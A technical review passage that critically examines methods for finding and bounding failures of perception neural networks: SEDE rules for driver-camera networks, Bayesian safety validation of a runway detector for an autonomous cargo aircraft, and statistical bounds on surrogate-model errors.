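Taken together, the rules in the list predict that the network fails when the head is turned more than about 50 degrees to the left. Between 13 and 50 degrees, they predict failure only if the head is also tilted more than 60 degrees. The 30-degree threshold in line 3 does not affect the prediction, because line 5 also predicts failure for the remaining strongly tilted heads. An engineer who copied only line 3 into a safety document would give the wrong boundary for failure.

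PART leaves out parameters that do not separate the failing images from the passing ones. If every failing image in a cluster shows a head tipped up by more than 10 degrees, the passing images usually do too, because the search made them as similar as possible to the failing ones. SEDE therefore adds a range for each omitted parameter, from its lowest to its highest value among the failing images. In the example, this adds the condition "head tipped up more than 10 degrees" to the whole list.

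At the learned limit of 50.34 degrees, the search found failures on one side and successes on the other. The added limit of 10 degrees of upward tip only marks where the failing images ended, and the network might fail just as often at 5 degrees. A manufacturer that wanted to exclude the region from use could not rely on the added limits.

The added ranges also make the rules narrow. If each range spans 70% of the values the simulator allows, 13 of them together cover about 1% of all settings, and 23 of them cover about 0.03%.

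### What the simulators could not draw

PaiR produced images for 27 of the 31 clusters: seven of ten for the Faces pose network, all eleven for the Humans pose network and nine of ten for the landmark network. For one of the 27, the next search found no image on which the network failed. Fahmy and colleagues think the real cause for that cluster may have been jewellery, which their simulator does not draw. They analysed the remaining 26.

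So five of the clusters of real failures (16%) have no rule. Because clusters differ in size, these five could contain more or less than 16% of the failing photographs.

One strength of SEDE is that it reveals these gaps, which engineers who began with simulated images would not see. An assurance case could list the five clusters as known failures that the simulated evidence does not cover. The reason for each gap is less certain. Fahmy and colleagues attribute the four clusters that PaiR missed to the smaller number of parameters in IEE-Faces. But NSGA-II, a standard search algorithm, reached only 23 clusters with the same simulators and time, so a better search than PaiR might reach more than PaiR's 27.

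Neither simulator has a parameter for glasses, hats or face masks. Real drivers wear all of these, as the data in *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025) show. The data also include reflections, sudden changes of light and different camera positions, and the paper lists vibration as another problem on the road. Some newer synthetic images of car cabins, including some in *Towards In-Vehicle Multi-Task Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024), show headwear and facewear. For rule learning, the simulator would also have to record what each person is wearing as a parameter.

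Even the 27 reproduced clusters call for some caution, because an image belongs to a cluster if its heatmap is close to the cluster's centre, whether or not the image looks like the photographs. SEDE's images were on average 81% and 55% closer to the cluster centres than random failing simulated images for the two pose networks, but only 25% closer for the landmark network. The widest landmark cluster has a radius of about 75, and random failing images lie on average between 42 and 73 from the centres of the nine reproduced clusters. Most failing images would therefore probably count as members of that cluster, whatever made them fail.

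### How often the networks fail inside the rules

Fahmy and colleagues tested each rule by rendering 500 new images with random settings that satisfied it. The averages in the last column weight every rule equally.

| Network | Rules | Correct on random simulated images | Correct inside the rules, worst to best | Correct inside the rules, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces pose | 7 | 87.0% | 6.2–79.8% | 50.0% |
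| Humans pose | 10 | 85.2% | 34.0–66.6% | 49.2% |
| Landmarks | 9 | 43.2% | 2.0–39.2% | 26.0% |

The difference from random images was statistically significant for 25 of the 26 rules, and would remain so for 21 under a stricter threshold that accounts for making 26 comparisons. For the pose networks, the rules describe regions of the simulator where failures are much more common, about 50% compared with 13% to 15% for random images. The landmark network's rules are less informative because it fails on 57% of random simulated images, and the failure rate is only 67% to 70% under several of its rules.

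Excluding these regions would probably not make the networks much safer, even in the simulator. Suppose that the seven rules for the Faces pose network each cover 1% of settings and do not overlap. With an average failure rate of 50% inside them, the residual failure rate is

(0.13 − 0.50 × 0.07) / 0.93 ≈ 10.2%,

compared with 13% before.

### The same networks on real photographs

All the error rates in the table come from simulated images. The Faces and Humans pose networks scored 87.1% and 85.2% on their full simulated test sets, but only 51.7% and 51.0% on real photographs. The landmark network scored higher on real images (80.1%) than on simulated ones (43.2%).

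The pose networks' real failure rate is more than three times the simulated one, so the simulated rate gives false confidence. For the landmark network, the simulator greatly overstates the failure rate. The Faces pose network and the landmark network both use IEE-Faces, so no single correction for that simulator could be right for both. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also found errors in both directions in driving trials.

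These scores make the rules' error rates hard to use as estimates for real cameras. The Faces pose network fails on 48% of the real photographs, but five of its seven rules have simulated failure rates below that, the lowest being 20%. Applied to real cameras, these rates would imply that the network fails less often inside most of its failure regions than it does on average.

Some of the 35-point drop may come from harder poses in the real images rather than a lack of realism in the simulated ones. The simulated test images have randomly chosen settings, while the real ones show whatever poses one person took in front of a Kinect. BIWI records the head's angles in every image, so researchers could select simulated images with the same poses and see how much of the drop remains.

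Testing on only one person is a more serious limitation. If the 500 photographs were independent, the score of about 51% would be uncertain by four or five points either way. But 500 pictures of one face cannot show how much the score varies between drivers, and this variation could be much larger.

The landmark network apparently scored low on simulated images because it had overfitted to the ones it was trained on. Before it had seen any real photographs, it scored 99.9% on those training images but only 44.4% on other simulated images, so the later training on real faces did not cause the problem. Because of this overfitting, its simulated failures may reveal little about real ones.

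The more detailed simulator, IEE-Humans, did not bring scores on simulated and real images closer together. On photographs of the same person, the two pose networks' scores dropped by 34 points with IEE-Humans and 35 with IEE-Faces. IEE-Humans did help in another way, since PaiR could reproduce all of its network's clusters.

### What real failures and retraining support

Fahmy and colleagues have an answer to the objection that their rules describe only a simulator. Every cluster consists of real failures, and SEDE accepts a simulated image only if the network reacts to it in a similar way.

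This is good evidence that the failures are worth investigating, and it supports the claim that the network has failed on real photographs in conditions that resemble the rule. It doesn't show how often the network fails in those conditions, because a cluster contains only failures. If a cluster has 20 photographs of a head turned far to the left, and the network got another five such photographs right, its failure rate for that pose is 80%. If it got 180 right, the rate is 10%. To find the rate, researchers would need to collect real photographs that satisfy the rule, including ones the network gets right, from people whose photographs weren't used to create the rule.

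The rules also helped improve the networks on real data. Fahmy and colleagues rendered 50 images for each rule and retrained each network on them, all the real training photographs and 5% of the original simulated images. For comparison, they also retrained with the same number of random simulated images, and with images that HUDD picked from a random pool because they were close to the clusters.

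| Network | Real images correct before retraining | After, with random images | After, with HUDD's selection | After, with SEDE's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces pose | 51.7% | 44.3% | 45.8% | 56.2% |
| Humans pose | 51.0% | 55.6% | 60.7% | 69.7% |
| Landmarks | 80.1% | 77.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |

SEDE's gains were 4.5, 18.7 and 6.1 percentage points, and it beat both alternatives each time. Adding random simulated images made two of the networks worse, so SEDE's gains did not come just from having more images. The images made with the rules evidently have something in common with the real failures.

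The size of the gains is less trustworthy, because the test photographs influenced the training. Fahmy and colleagues clustered failures from the test set, derived rules from the clusters, and used the rules to generate new training images. In each of ten rounds, they also retrained the network three times and kept the version that scored highest on the test set, then reported the average over the rounds. They selected versions this way for all three methods, and HUDD also used the clusters, so SEDE's lead over HUDD is fairly convincing. But the gains on new drivers could well be smaller, especially for the pose networks, because part of their improvement may be specific to one person's face.

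Retraining can improve a model even if a rule's boundaries are misplaced, because images from inside them can still be useful for training. The gains therefore do not show that the boundaries are accurate enough for excluding conditions.

### Generated images instead of rendered ones

Some of the same researchers later tried to make the simulated images more realistic. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) note in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* that some settings, including car interiors, lack high-fidelity simulators. Their method, DESIGNATE, redraws a simulator's output with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator. They tested it on images of street scenes and the surface of Mars, but not on images of drivers.

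For the street scenes, a search algorithm chooses the position and direction of a car in the simulator AirSim. AirSim produces a map that labels every pixel as road, car, building and so on, and the GAN turns this map into a realistic picture of a European street. The network under test must recover the map from the picture. The search favours settings where the network does badly and the pictures differ from one another. Retraining the network on the results raised its accuracy by eight percentage points.

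This moves part of the sim-to-real gap into the GAN. Attaoui and colleagues assume that the map still correctly labels the redrawn picture. If the GAN leaves out a car that is on the map, the test records a spurious failure when the network doesn't detect it. They acknowledge that such mismatches occur and try to separate irrelevant images from useful ones during the search. They also trained the GAN on the same photographs as the network under test, so it is unlikely to produce conditions that those photographs lack. Because the search varies only position and direction, it yields examples for an engineer to inspect but little from which to learn a readable rule.

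Other methods don't use simulator parameters. Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, use ordinary sentences to describe the conditions in which a model does badly. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) uses text prompts to generate images of rare combinations, and calls for more controllable and reliable image generation. Some methods search the internal coordinates of an image generator. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (2024) does this with corrupted pictures of digits, and *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) does it to find varied failures close to existing images. All these methods can find failures that no simulator has a setting for, but a sentence or an internal coordinate has no threshold in degrees or metres that a car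 could check against a sensor.

Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024), in *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, keep named settings while using a generative model. Their method, BEV2EGO, starts from an overhead plan of a road that sets each car's position, angle, type, colour and size. A diffusion model, another kind of image generator, then adds the surroundings. They generated 1,200 scenes with two cars and made nine versions of each, so an error that persists across versions probably comes from the chosen settings.

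YOLOv5x6, the detector with the best score on a standard benchmark, had an average score of 31.5% for failing to recognise a car, compared with 11.2% for a version of Faster R-CNN that ranks well below it on the benchmark. Sports cars were the hardest type to recognise for nearly all the detectors.

Boreiko and colleagues also compared their results on generated images with results on 600 images made by cutting cars out of real photographs and placing one in front of another, with different amounts of overlap. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.91, which is high, but it compares only the order of the scores. It would be just as high if every failure rate on the generated images were half the real one, which would be a serious error in a safety argument. The comparison also covered only overlap between cars seen from the side. For the other settings, they report that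 no collection of real photographs has the matching scenes and labels needed for a comparison.

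## Estimating a runway detector's failure probability from 999 simulated images

The studies of car detectors and driver cameras found conditions in which a network often fails but did not estimate how often it would fail in service. In 2023, Moss and colleagues introduced Bayesian safety validation, which produces such an estimate. The method searches a simulator for failures, fits a surrogate model to the results, and weights the predicted failures by how likely each condition is in operation.

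Moss and colleagues tried the method on a neural network that finds runways in images from a forward-facing camera. The network outputs a box around the runway and the positions of the runway's four corners, which other software uses to calculate the aircraft's position. Two of the four researchers worked at Xwing, a San Francisco company that was converting Cessna Caravan cargo planes to fly without a pilot on board, and Xwing funded the study.

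### Predicting results between the tests

The surrogate is a Gaussian process. It assumes that similar settings tend to give similar results, so each test affects nearby predictions most. Each prediction has a standard deviation, σ̂, which is small near a test and large far from all of them.

A formula called the kernel determines how quickly the influence fades. Moss and colleagues used

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′| / ℓ),

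with ℓ about 0.9. After a single test, the prediction at a distance of ℓ is 37% of the tested value. They fixed the kernel in advance, so σ̂ depends only on where the tests were and not on their results. If passes and failures alternate unpredictably in some area, σ̂ there is no larger than it would be if every test had passed.

A Gaussian process can predict any number, but each test of the detector ends in a pass (0) or a failure (1). Fitting it directly to zeros and ones could give "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. Moss and colleagues therefore convert each result to log-odds first, a step called the logit transform. Apart from a scaling constant, it is

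z = log(φ / (1 − φ)), where φ is 1 − ε for a failure and ε for a pass.

The small number ε is needed because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite. If ε is 0.01, a failure becomes +4.6 and a pass becomes −4.6. The Gaussian process predicts z at untested settings, and the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns the prediction back into a probability.

If the only test so far was a failure, then at a distance of ℓ from it, z is 37% of 4.6, or 1.7, and the predicted failure probability is about 85%. Halfway between a failed test and a passed test, their influences cancel and the prediction is 50%, so the surrogate's failure boundary lies there. The prediction is also close to 50% far from every test, because the method starts by assuming that failing and passing are equally likely.

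### Choosing the next images

Each round adds one test from each of three selection rules, then refits the surrogate. In the formulas below, p(x) is the operational distribution, f̂(x) is the predicted failure probability, t is the round number and a is a constant.

Exploration picks the setting with the largest value of σ̂(x) · p(x)^(1/at). This favors conditions that are both uncertain and likely, but likelihood matters less with each round. If a is 1, a setting 100 times rarer than another gets 1% as much weight in the first round and 63% as much in the tenth. The search therefore starts with common conditions and eventually covers the whole space.

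Boundary refinement picks the x that maximizes [f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) + 0.1σ̂(x)] · p(x)^(1/at). The product f̂(1 − f̂) peaks where f̂ is 0.5, so the chosen points lie close to the predicted boundary, and testing them locates it more precisely.

Failure sampling draws a setting at random from the region where the surrogate predicts failure, favouring settings likely in operation. For this step, a setting counts as a predicted failure if f̂ + 0.1σ̂ is at least 0.5, which includes some uncertain settings where f̂ is below 0.5.

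### Weighting the failures

A search for failures will find far more of them than normal operation would, and importance weighting corrects for this. If the search tests a condition ten times as often as it occurs in service, each result from that condition counts for one tenth. In general, the weight is p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is how often x occurs in service and q(x) is how often the search tests it.

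For a system that always gives the same result at the same settings, Moss and colleagues use a simpler calculation. They place a grid of 500 by 500 points over the two parameters, let the surrogate predict pass or fail at each point, and compute

p̂ = Σ p(x)ĝ(x) / Σ p(x),

where ĝ(x) is 1 if f̂(x) is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the share of the total operational weight that falls on predicted failures.

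A grid of twelve points is small enough to work by hand. The weights below come from the distributions that Moss and colleagues assumed for the runway detector, scaled so that a 3-degree approach at distance zero would have weight 1. The predictions are invented, and F means failure.

| Distance to runway | 2° approach | 3° approach | 4° approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nautical miles | 0.119 | 0.882 | 0.119 |
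| 1.5 nautical miles | 0.044 | 0.325 | 0.044 |
| 2.5 nautical miles | 0.0059 F | 0.0439 | 0.0059 F |
| 3.5 nautical miles | 0.0003 F | 0.0022 F | 0.0003 F |

The five failing points have a total weight of 0.0146, out of 1.59 for all twelve, so p̂ is about 0.9%. The network fails at 42% of the grid points, but most of those failures are in conditions that are rare under the distribution. If the surrogate also predicted failure for a 3-degree approach at 2.5 nautical miles, the estimate would rise to 3.7%. A wrong prediction at that one point would change the estimate more than wrong predictions at all five failing points together, which is why the selection rules favour likely conditions.

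Importance sampling gives unbiased estimates when the weights are applied to the system's actual results. Moss and colleagues cite unbiasedness as an advantage of the method, but the grid formula applies the weights to the surrogate's predictions, so any error in the surrogate carries over into p̂.

### Problems with known answers

Nobody knows the runway detector's true failure probability, so Moss and colleagues first tested the method on three mathematical functions whose failure probabilities they could calculate. One, called Representative, has a failure region shaped like the one they had observed for the runway detector. Squares has two separate square regions, and Mixture has three rounded ones.

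On Representative, failures are so rare under the assumed distribution that plain random sampling gave no estimate from 252,500 samples. After 999 tests, Bayesian safety validation gave an estimate that differed from the true value by 0.7%. Moss and colleagues also fitted the same Gaussian process to 999 tests chosen in simpler ways, such as a regular grid or uniform random sampling. Those estimates were off by 26% to 58%, even though each surrogate classified more than 99% of the area correctly. Their few errors were evidently in places that contain much of the failure probability.

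The results were similar on Squares, with an error of 0.7% compared with 17% to 27% for the simpler methods. On Mixture the advantage mostly disappeared, and the Sobol sequence, a standard way of spreading tests evenly, did about as well.

Moss and colleagues repeated the Squares test with every combination of the three selection rules to see what each rule contributes. They gave each combination 90 tests and averaged the results over five runs.

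| Selection rules used | Error in estimated failure probability | Share of tests that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4.4% | 4% |
| Boundary refinement | 93.7% | 41% |
| Failure sampling | 21.7% | 71% |
| Exploration and boundary refinement | 18.5% | 19% |
| Boundary refinement and failure sampling | 24.8% | 44% |
| Exploration and failure sampling | 10.1% | 32% |
| All three | 3.6% | 30% |

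Boundary refinement does very badly alone because it can use its whole budget tracing one square and never find the other. Failure sampling has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Exploration is the only rule essential to the estimate.

The evidence for adding the other two is weaker than the method's description suggests. Exploration alone had an error of 4.4%, and with only five runs, the difference from 3.6% could easily be chance. Combining all three did find about seven times as many failures, including likelier ones, which helps engineers who need examples to repair the network. For estimating the failure probability, the comparison on Representative is better evidence for the full method, because failures there are rare, as they should be for an aircraft.

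### The detector in X-Plane

Moss and colleagues used the flight simulator X-Plane to generate images for the runway detector. They varied the glide slope, which is the angle of descent towards the runway, from 1 to 7 degrees, and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. On a normal 3-degree approach, an aircraft 4 nautical miles out is about 1,270 feet above the runway. They counted a failure when the network did not detect a runway that was in the image.

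They assumed glide slopes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. For distance from the runway, they used the right-hand half of a normal distribution centred at zero, with a standard deviation of 1 nautical mile, cut off at 4 nautical miles.

The search ran for 333 rounds and tested 999 images. The network missed the runway in 571 of them (57%). The weighted estimate of the failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 0.58%. Plain sampling from the assumed distributions would have produced about six failures in 999 images, which is too few to show where failures occur and enough for only a rough estimate of their probability.

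The estimate settled after just over 400 tests, which suggests that the method is efficient. The estimate could still be wrong, because a failure region that the search never entered would not have affected it. Li and colleagues counted the surrogate's mistakes in their weather study, but Moss and colleagues could not do so because the runway detector's true boundary is unknown. They also give no confidence interval for their estimate of 5.8 × 10⁻³.

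The published figures allow a rough estimate of where the network fails. The most likely failure the search found has a probability density of 0.02 under the assumed distributions, compared with a peak of about 0.64. This means that no image tested on a 3-degree approach failed within about 2.5 nautical miles of the runway. If the network failed at every distance beyond some limit, regardless of glide slope, that limit would have to be about 2.8 nautical miles to give the estimated failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³. The real failure region has several separate parts, but runways that are far away, and therefore small in the image, probably account for a large share of the estimated probability.

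### How the assumed approaches set the answer

Moss and colleagues write that the estimate depends largely on the choice of operational distribution and that engineers should learn this distribution from recorded flights. With their distribution of distances, the simplified detector that fails beyond 2.8 nautical miles has a failure probability of 0.58%. Increasing the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5 nautical miles raises the same detector's failure probability about tenfold, to 5.9%.

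It is not obvious which distribution is right. If an aircraft descends at a steady speed and its camera takes pictures at regular intervals, it produces about as many images between 3 and 4 nautical miles as between 0 and 1. When every distance counts equally, the same simplified detector fails on 32% of images. Moss and colleagues chose a distribution that favours short distances because detecting the runway matters more as the aircraft gets closer. That is reasonable, but it makes p(x) partly a measure of importance, so 5.8 × 10⁻³ is not the fraction of camera images on which the detector would fail.

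The companion paper *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) adds to the doubt about the figure. It uses the same method as one step in a complete certification argument for the runway detector. Its assumed standard deviations are 0.3 degrees for the glide slope and 1.5 nautical miles for distance, and its search stops after 33 rounds instead of 333, yet the estimate is the same, 5.8 × 10⁻³. With a wider spread of distances, a detector that does badly far from the runway should get a noticeably higher estimate. The matching result therefore does not confirm the original figure. The network may have differed between the two papers, or the shorter search may have produced a rougher surrogate that happened to give the same number.

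### Comparing the estimate with a requirement

Durand and colleagues start from an illustrative table of aircraft functions, the ways each can fail and the maximum probability allowed for each failure. It classes "runway not detected" as a major failure, with a limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach, and the estimate is 58 times that limit. They chose an example that misses the requirement in order to show what an applicant could do next.

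The limit applies to a whole approach, while the estimate, like the car detector's error rates, is per image. A detector that fails only beyond 2.8 nautical miles would miss the runway at the start of every approach that begins further out, then detect it in every closer image. Its failure rate per approach could be 100% or zero, depending on how late the first detection is allowed to be. A safety argument would have to define how many consecutive misses, and at what distance, count as a failed approach.

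The definition of failure also leaves out mistakes that may be worse than a miss. If the network finds the runway but misplaces its corners, the test counts as a pass, although the software may then calculate a wrong position. In the same illustrative table, a wrong latitude from the function that locates the aircraft is a hazardous failure, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per approach. To guard against such errors, a separate health monitor checks whether the corners form a plausible runway and whether the position has jumped, and the system compares the result with satellite navigation. These checks reduce the risk, but the test on 999 simulated images did not cover them.

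As one remedy, Durand and colleagues suggest using the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, which they expect would bring its failure probability under 10⁻⁴. This restriction is much more practical than the rules for the car detector. The aircraft controls when the detector is switched on and can get its distance from satellite navigation, so the restriction does not depend on the network detecting its own failure. But if the camera is meant to take over when satellite navigation is lost, the distance would have to come from another source.

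The restriction also shows how a fitted surface can lead to a readable rule. An engineer can easily plot a surface over two parameters and choose a simple limit on the safe side of the boundary. The resulting rule, "do not use the detector beyond 2 nautical miles", is as clear as any that a decision tree produces. Nobody could draw a surface over six parameters, so extracting such a rule would again need a separate method.

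Direct testing would take about 30,000 independent images without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate within 2 nautical miles is below 10⁻⁴. The surrogate needs far fewer images, but only because it assumes that the network behaves similarly at untested settings near the tested ones. Even a small misclassified area close to the runway could by itself raise the failure rate to 10⁻⁴.

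### Conditions the search did not vary

The surrogate has only two parameters, which is very few for a system that has to work in all kinds of weather. It omits time of day, cloud, the aircraft's roll angle and the choice of runway, so the estimate cannot include failures that depend on them. Moss and colleagues write that the method could extend to such parameters, but their grid would become too large, because 500 points along each of six parameters make more than 10¹⁶ points. They recommend adaptive sampling for larger problems.

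If the weather varies but is not a parameter, the detector may pass in one image and fail in another at the same slope and distance, so no fixed boundary separates passes from failures. For this situation, Moss and colleagues provide a second version of the method, which applies the weights p(x)/q(x) to the actual test results instead of the surrogate's predictions and gives a confidence interval. They tested it on a simulated navigation problem in which about 4.1 in 10,000 runs fail. About 9% of the tests that the method chose were failures, and its estimate varied less than that of plain sampling, even though it used fewer tests. They did not use this version on the runway detector.

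To check the sim-to-real gap, Moss and colleagues propose flying a representative subset of the tested conditions that are safe to fly and comparing the detector's output in flight with its output in simulation. The important distances are easy to reach because an aircraft on an ordinary 3-degree approach passes through all of them.

Very steep and very shallow approaches would mostly have to be tested in simulation. Under the distribution in the X-Plane study, slopes more than 1.5 degrees from normal have a probability of about 0.3%. That is 27 times the 10⁻⁴ limit, so failures on these slopes alone could violate the requirement. With the companion paper's standard deviation of 0.3 degrees, the same slopes have a probability of less than one in a million. Only flight records could show which figure is more accurate, and they would need to cover a very large number of approaches because such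 slopes are rare.

Xwing could have made a first comparison using real images it already had. Durand and colleagues describe a certification set of 3,488 photographs from nine flights, which the network's developers were not allowed to see. The company stored the time, location and aircraft attitude with its images, so it could have plotted misses against distance and compared the plot with the surrogate. Durand and colleagues instead report average precision scores on a separate validation set, including 0.99 for the runway corners. These scores show that the network usually did well on real images, but they don't include a miss rate at 3 nautical miles. Nine flights would also be a small sample, because images from the same approach look much alike.

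### What became of Xwing's certification project

Both papers state that the work was supplementing the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Xwing had submitted its certification plan in April 2023. *Xwing moves forward with autonomous cargo flight certification* (Sampson, 2023) reports that this was the first time the FAA had assigned resources to an uncrewed aircraft for a standard airworthiness certificate, the kind that ordinary passenger and cargo planes hold. Xwing described the project as the first of its type to include AI, which it used for operations at or around runways. The company's test aircraft was flying under an experimental licence at the time.

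Joby Aviation, which develops electric air taxis, acquired Xwing in 2024, before Xwing had completed the process. AIN reported the acquisition that June in *Joby Aviation Acquires Autonomous Flight Pioneer Xwing* (2024). By then the system had completed 250 fully autonomous flights and more than 500 automatic landings, according to figures from Joby that FlightGlobal published.

Joby has kept flying the converted Caravan, partly for military customers. It took part in a US Air Force exercise in the Pacific in July 2025, which Clouse (2025) describes in *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise*. In September 2026 it flew 3,199 miles across the United States with a safety pilot on board who made no control inputs, according to Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026). A pilot on the ground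 supervises the aircraft and acts as pilot in command.

These flights are evidence that the whole system works, including its landings, but not that the FAA accepted the argument built on the 999 images. Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026) reports more than 400 flights and 800 automated flight hours, but no certificate for the autonomy system and no results for the runway detector. The method is still available as open-source software, and Moss and colleagues published a revised version of their paper in an aerospace journal in 2024.

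The flight record is also too short to check the estimate. Even if the detector had found the runway on every one of 500 landings, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.6% per landing, 60 times the illustrative requirement.

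## Errors in the surrogate itself and how they can be bounded

The runway estimate of 5.8 × 10⁻³ rests on a surrogate's predictions, and nobody measured how often they disagreed with the simulator. Counting the disagreements in a fresh set of simulator runs can give a statistical upper limit on their rate. Most studies that do this cover flight control, cruise control and similar systems that don't process images. The same mathematics applies to perception systems, but the accuracy figures from those studies may not carry over.

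### Rules learned from predicted test results

Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, learned readable rules for when a system fails, so that experts could pick out spurious failures. They used 16 test subjects, none of which involves a perception system. Fifteen are requirements on five control models from Lockheed Martin, including an aircraft autopilot, and the other is software that divides a router's bandwidth among video calls and other traffic.

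According to one rule, the autopilot misses its target altitude if the pilot keeps the nose down and the throttle almost closed for the first 300 seconds. The rule is correct, but the failure is spurious because a pilot following the aircraft's handbook would do the opposite when climbing.

Each test produces a score, which is negative if the system fails. A surrogate predicts the score, and its average error on held-out runs sets a margin. If the prediction is 8 and the margin is 2, the range from 6 to 10 contains only passes, so the method records a pass without running the simulator. If the prediction is −1, the range from −3 to 1 contains both outcomes, so the method runs the simulator and refits the surrogate. The best version trains seven kinds of surrogate and uses whichever has the lowest error at the time.

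Jodat and colleagues compared this with methods that run every test but choose tests near an estimated boundary between passing and failing. They then applied the same rule learner to each set of tests. The table gives averages over all 16 subjects. Some of the accuracies come from Jodat's doctoral thesis, *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning* (2026).

| How the method obtained its tests | Accuracy of the rules | Precision for failures | Recall for failures |
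|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates predict the clear cases | 83% | 72% | 88% |
| Near a boundary from a regression tree | 78% | 64% | 85% |
| Near a boundary from logistic regression | 76% | 62% | 87% |
| Random | 72% | 57% | 83% |

The study measures savings by the size of the test sets generated in a given time. In the same time, the combination of seven surrogates produced test sets at least 33% larger than single surrogates did, but this doesn't show how many simulator runs a surrogate saves over plain simulation. The saving matters most for slow systems, such as the bandwidth software, which takes about four and a half minutes per run.

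For the 12 fastest subjects, the researchers could check every predicted result, and they found that 1.43% of the results in the test sets were wrong. The error rate among the predictions alone must have been higher, because the test sets also include results from actual runs. The finished rules still misclassify 17% of tests, so most of the surrogate gap probably arises when the rule learner reduces thousands of tests to a few short conditions.

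A recall of 88% means the rules miss 12% of failures. If a single system had exactly the average accuracy, precision and recall, 37% of all its tests would fail, as would about 8% of the tests outside the rules. These rates are for randomly chosen inputs and do not weight conditions by how often they occur in service.

For the autopilot, the handbook confirmed that 47 of 56 rules described spurious failures. The other nine might describe real faults, so dismissing all 56 as unrealistic in an assurance case could hide genuine failures.

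### From disagreement to a range for the failure probability

Let f(θ) be 1 if the simulated system fails at settings θ, and let ĝ(θ) be 1 if the surrogate predicts failure there. Both are 0 otherwise. P(f) and P(ĝ) are the probabilities of simulated and predicted failure. Every probability is taken under the operational distribution p(θ).

The surrogate can raise a false alarm, with probability a = P(ĝ = 1, f = 0), or miss a failure, with probability b = P(ĝ = 0, f = 1). Failures that it predicts correctly count towards both P(ĝ) and P(f), so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

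P(ĝ) − P(f) = a − b.

Neither a nor b can be negative, so the difference between them is never larger than their sum:

|P(ĝ) − P(f)| ≤ a + b = P(ĝ ≠ f).

Suppose the estimated failure probability is 0.0058, as for the runway detector, and the surrogate disagrees with the simulator on 0.5% of operational probability. The simulated failure probability may then be anywhere from 0.0008 to 0.0108. The upper bound is more than 13 times the lower bound, even though the surrogate agrees with the simulator 99.5% of the time.

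Counting false alarms and misses separately gives a better answer. If the 0.5% consists of 0.4% false alarms and 0.1% misses, the failure probability is 0.0058 − 0.004 + 0.001 = 0.0028. An upper limit requires only the miss rate b, since P(f) ≤ P(ĝ) + b.

Moss and colleagues' tests on functions with known answers showed that a surrogate's accuracy over an evenly spread grid can't replace P(ĝ ≠ f). Engineers have to draw the checking runs from p(θ) or reweight them to match it.

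Esposito and Picchiami, in *Formal Certification of Surrogate Models for Cyber-Physical Systems Verification*, applied a similar idea to a simulated water pump. They wanted to estimate the average error in the tank's water level to within 2%. Direct simulation needed about 60,610 runs. With a surrogate, they needed 1,000 runs for training and 4,471 for checking, which cut the total time by about 91%. The two methods gave nearly the same answer, 0.147 and 0.148.

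The final error limit can't be tighter than the surrogate's own average error, which was 1.1%. For a failure probability near 0.0058, the disagreement bound would guarantee 1% accuracy only if the surrogate disagreed with the simulator on less than 0.0058% of operation. Showing this would require about 52,000 random runs with no disagreements.

A surrogate whose relative error averages 1% can misestimate the mean by much more than 1%, contrary to what Esposito and Picchiami infer. Suppose the simulated value is 1 in 99% of scenarios and 100 in the rest, and the surrogate always predicts 1. Its relative error averages about 1%, but its estimate of the mean is about half the true value. A surrogate that does badly in rare, extreme scenarios, where many dangerous failures occur, could therefore pass a check on its average relative error.

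### How many runs without a failure

To declare a region safe, engineers can draw fresh settings from p(θ) inside it and run the simulator on each. If the true failure rate in the region is p, the probability that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below p, this probability must be at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For p = 10⁻³, the exact number required is 2,995 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the test needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, called binomial tail inversion, for any number of failures.

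Inside a region where a surrogate predicts only passes, every failure is a miss, so measuring the surrogate's misses by random sampling is the same test as measuring the region's failure rate. The surrogate therefore doesn't reduce the number of samples this test needs. It helps earlier, when engineers are deciding which region to propose.

The 3/p formula also assumes that engineers fixed the region before they saw the test results. Suppose they have 20 candidate regions, all with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and test each with 2,995 separate runs. Each region has a 5% chance of showing no failures. The chance that at least one region shows no failures, and so looks safer than it is, is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

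One solution is to choose a region using the existing results and then test only that region on fresh data. If the region fails and engineers adjust its boundary and retest, they have tested a second candidate. The alternative is to divide the permitted 5% error among all 20 candidates, which raises the number of runs for each to about 5,990.

The number of candidates can grow quickly. For the bandwidth software, Jodat and colleagues built rule models from 248 different sets of inputs and kept the two sets whose accuracy exceeded 80%. That was a sensible way to find useful rules, but using the corrected test to certify a safe region chosen from 248 candidates would take about 8,500 runs per candidate. They also selected rules for which every matching test had failed. If 20 tests match such a rule, its true precision could still be as low as 86%, and lower once the selection is taken into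 account.

### Conformal inference

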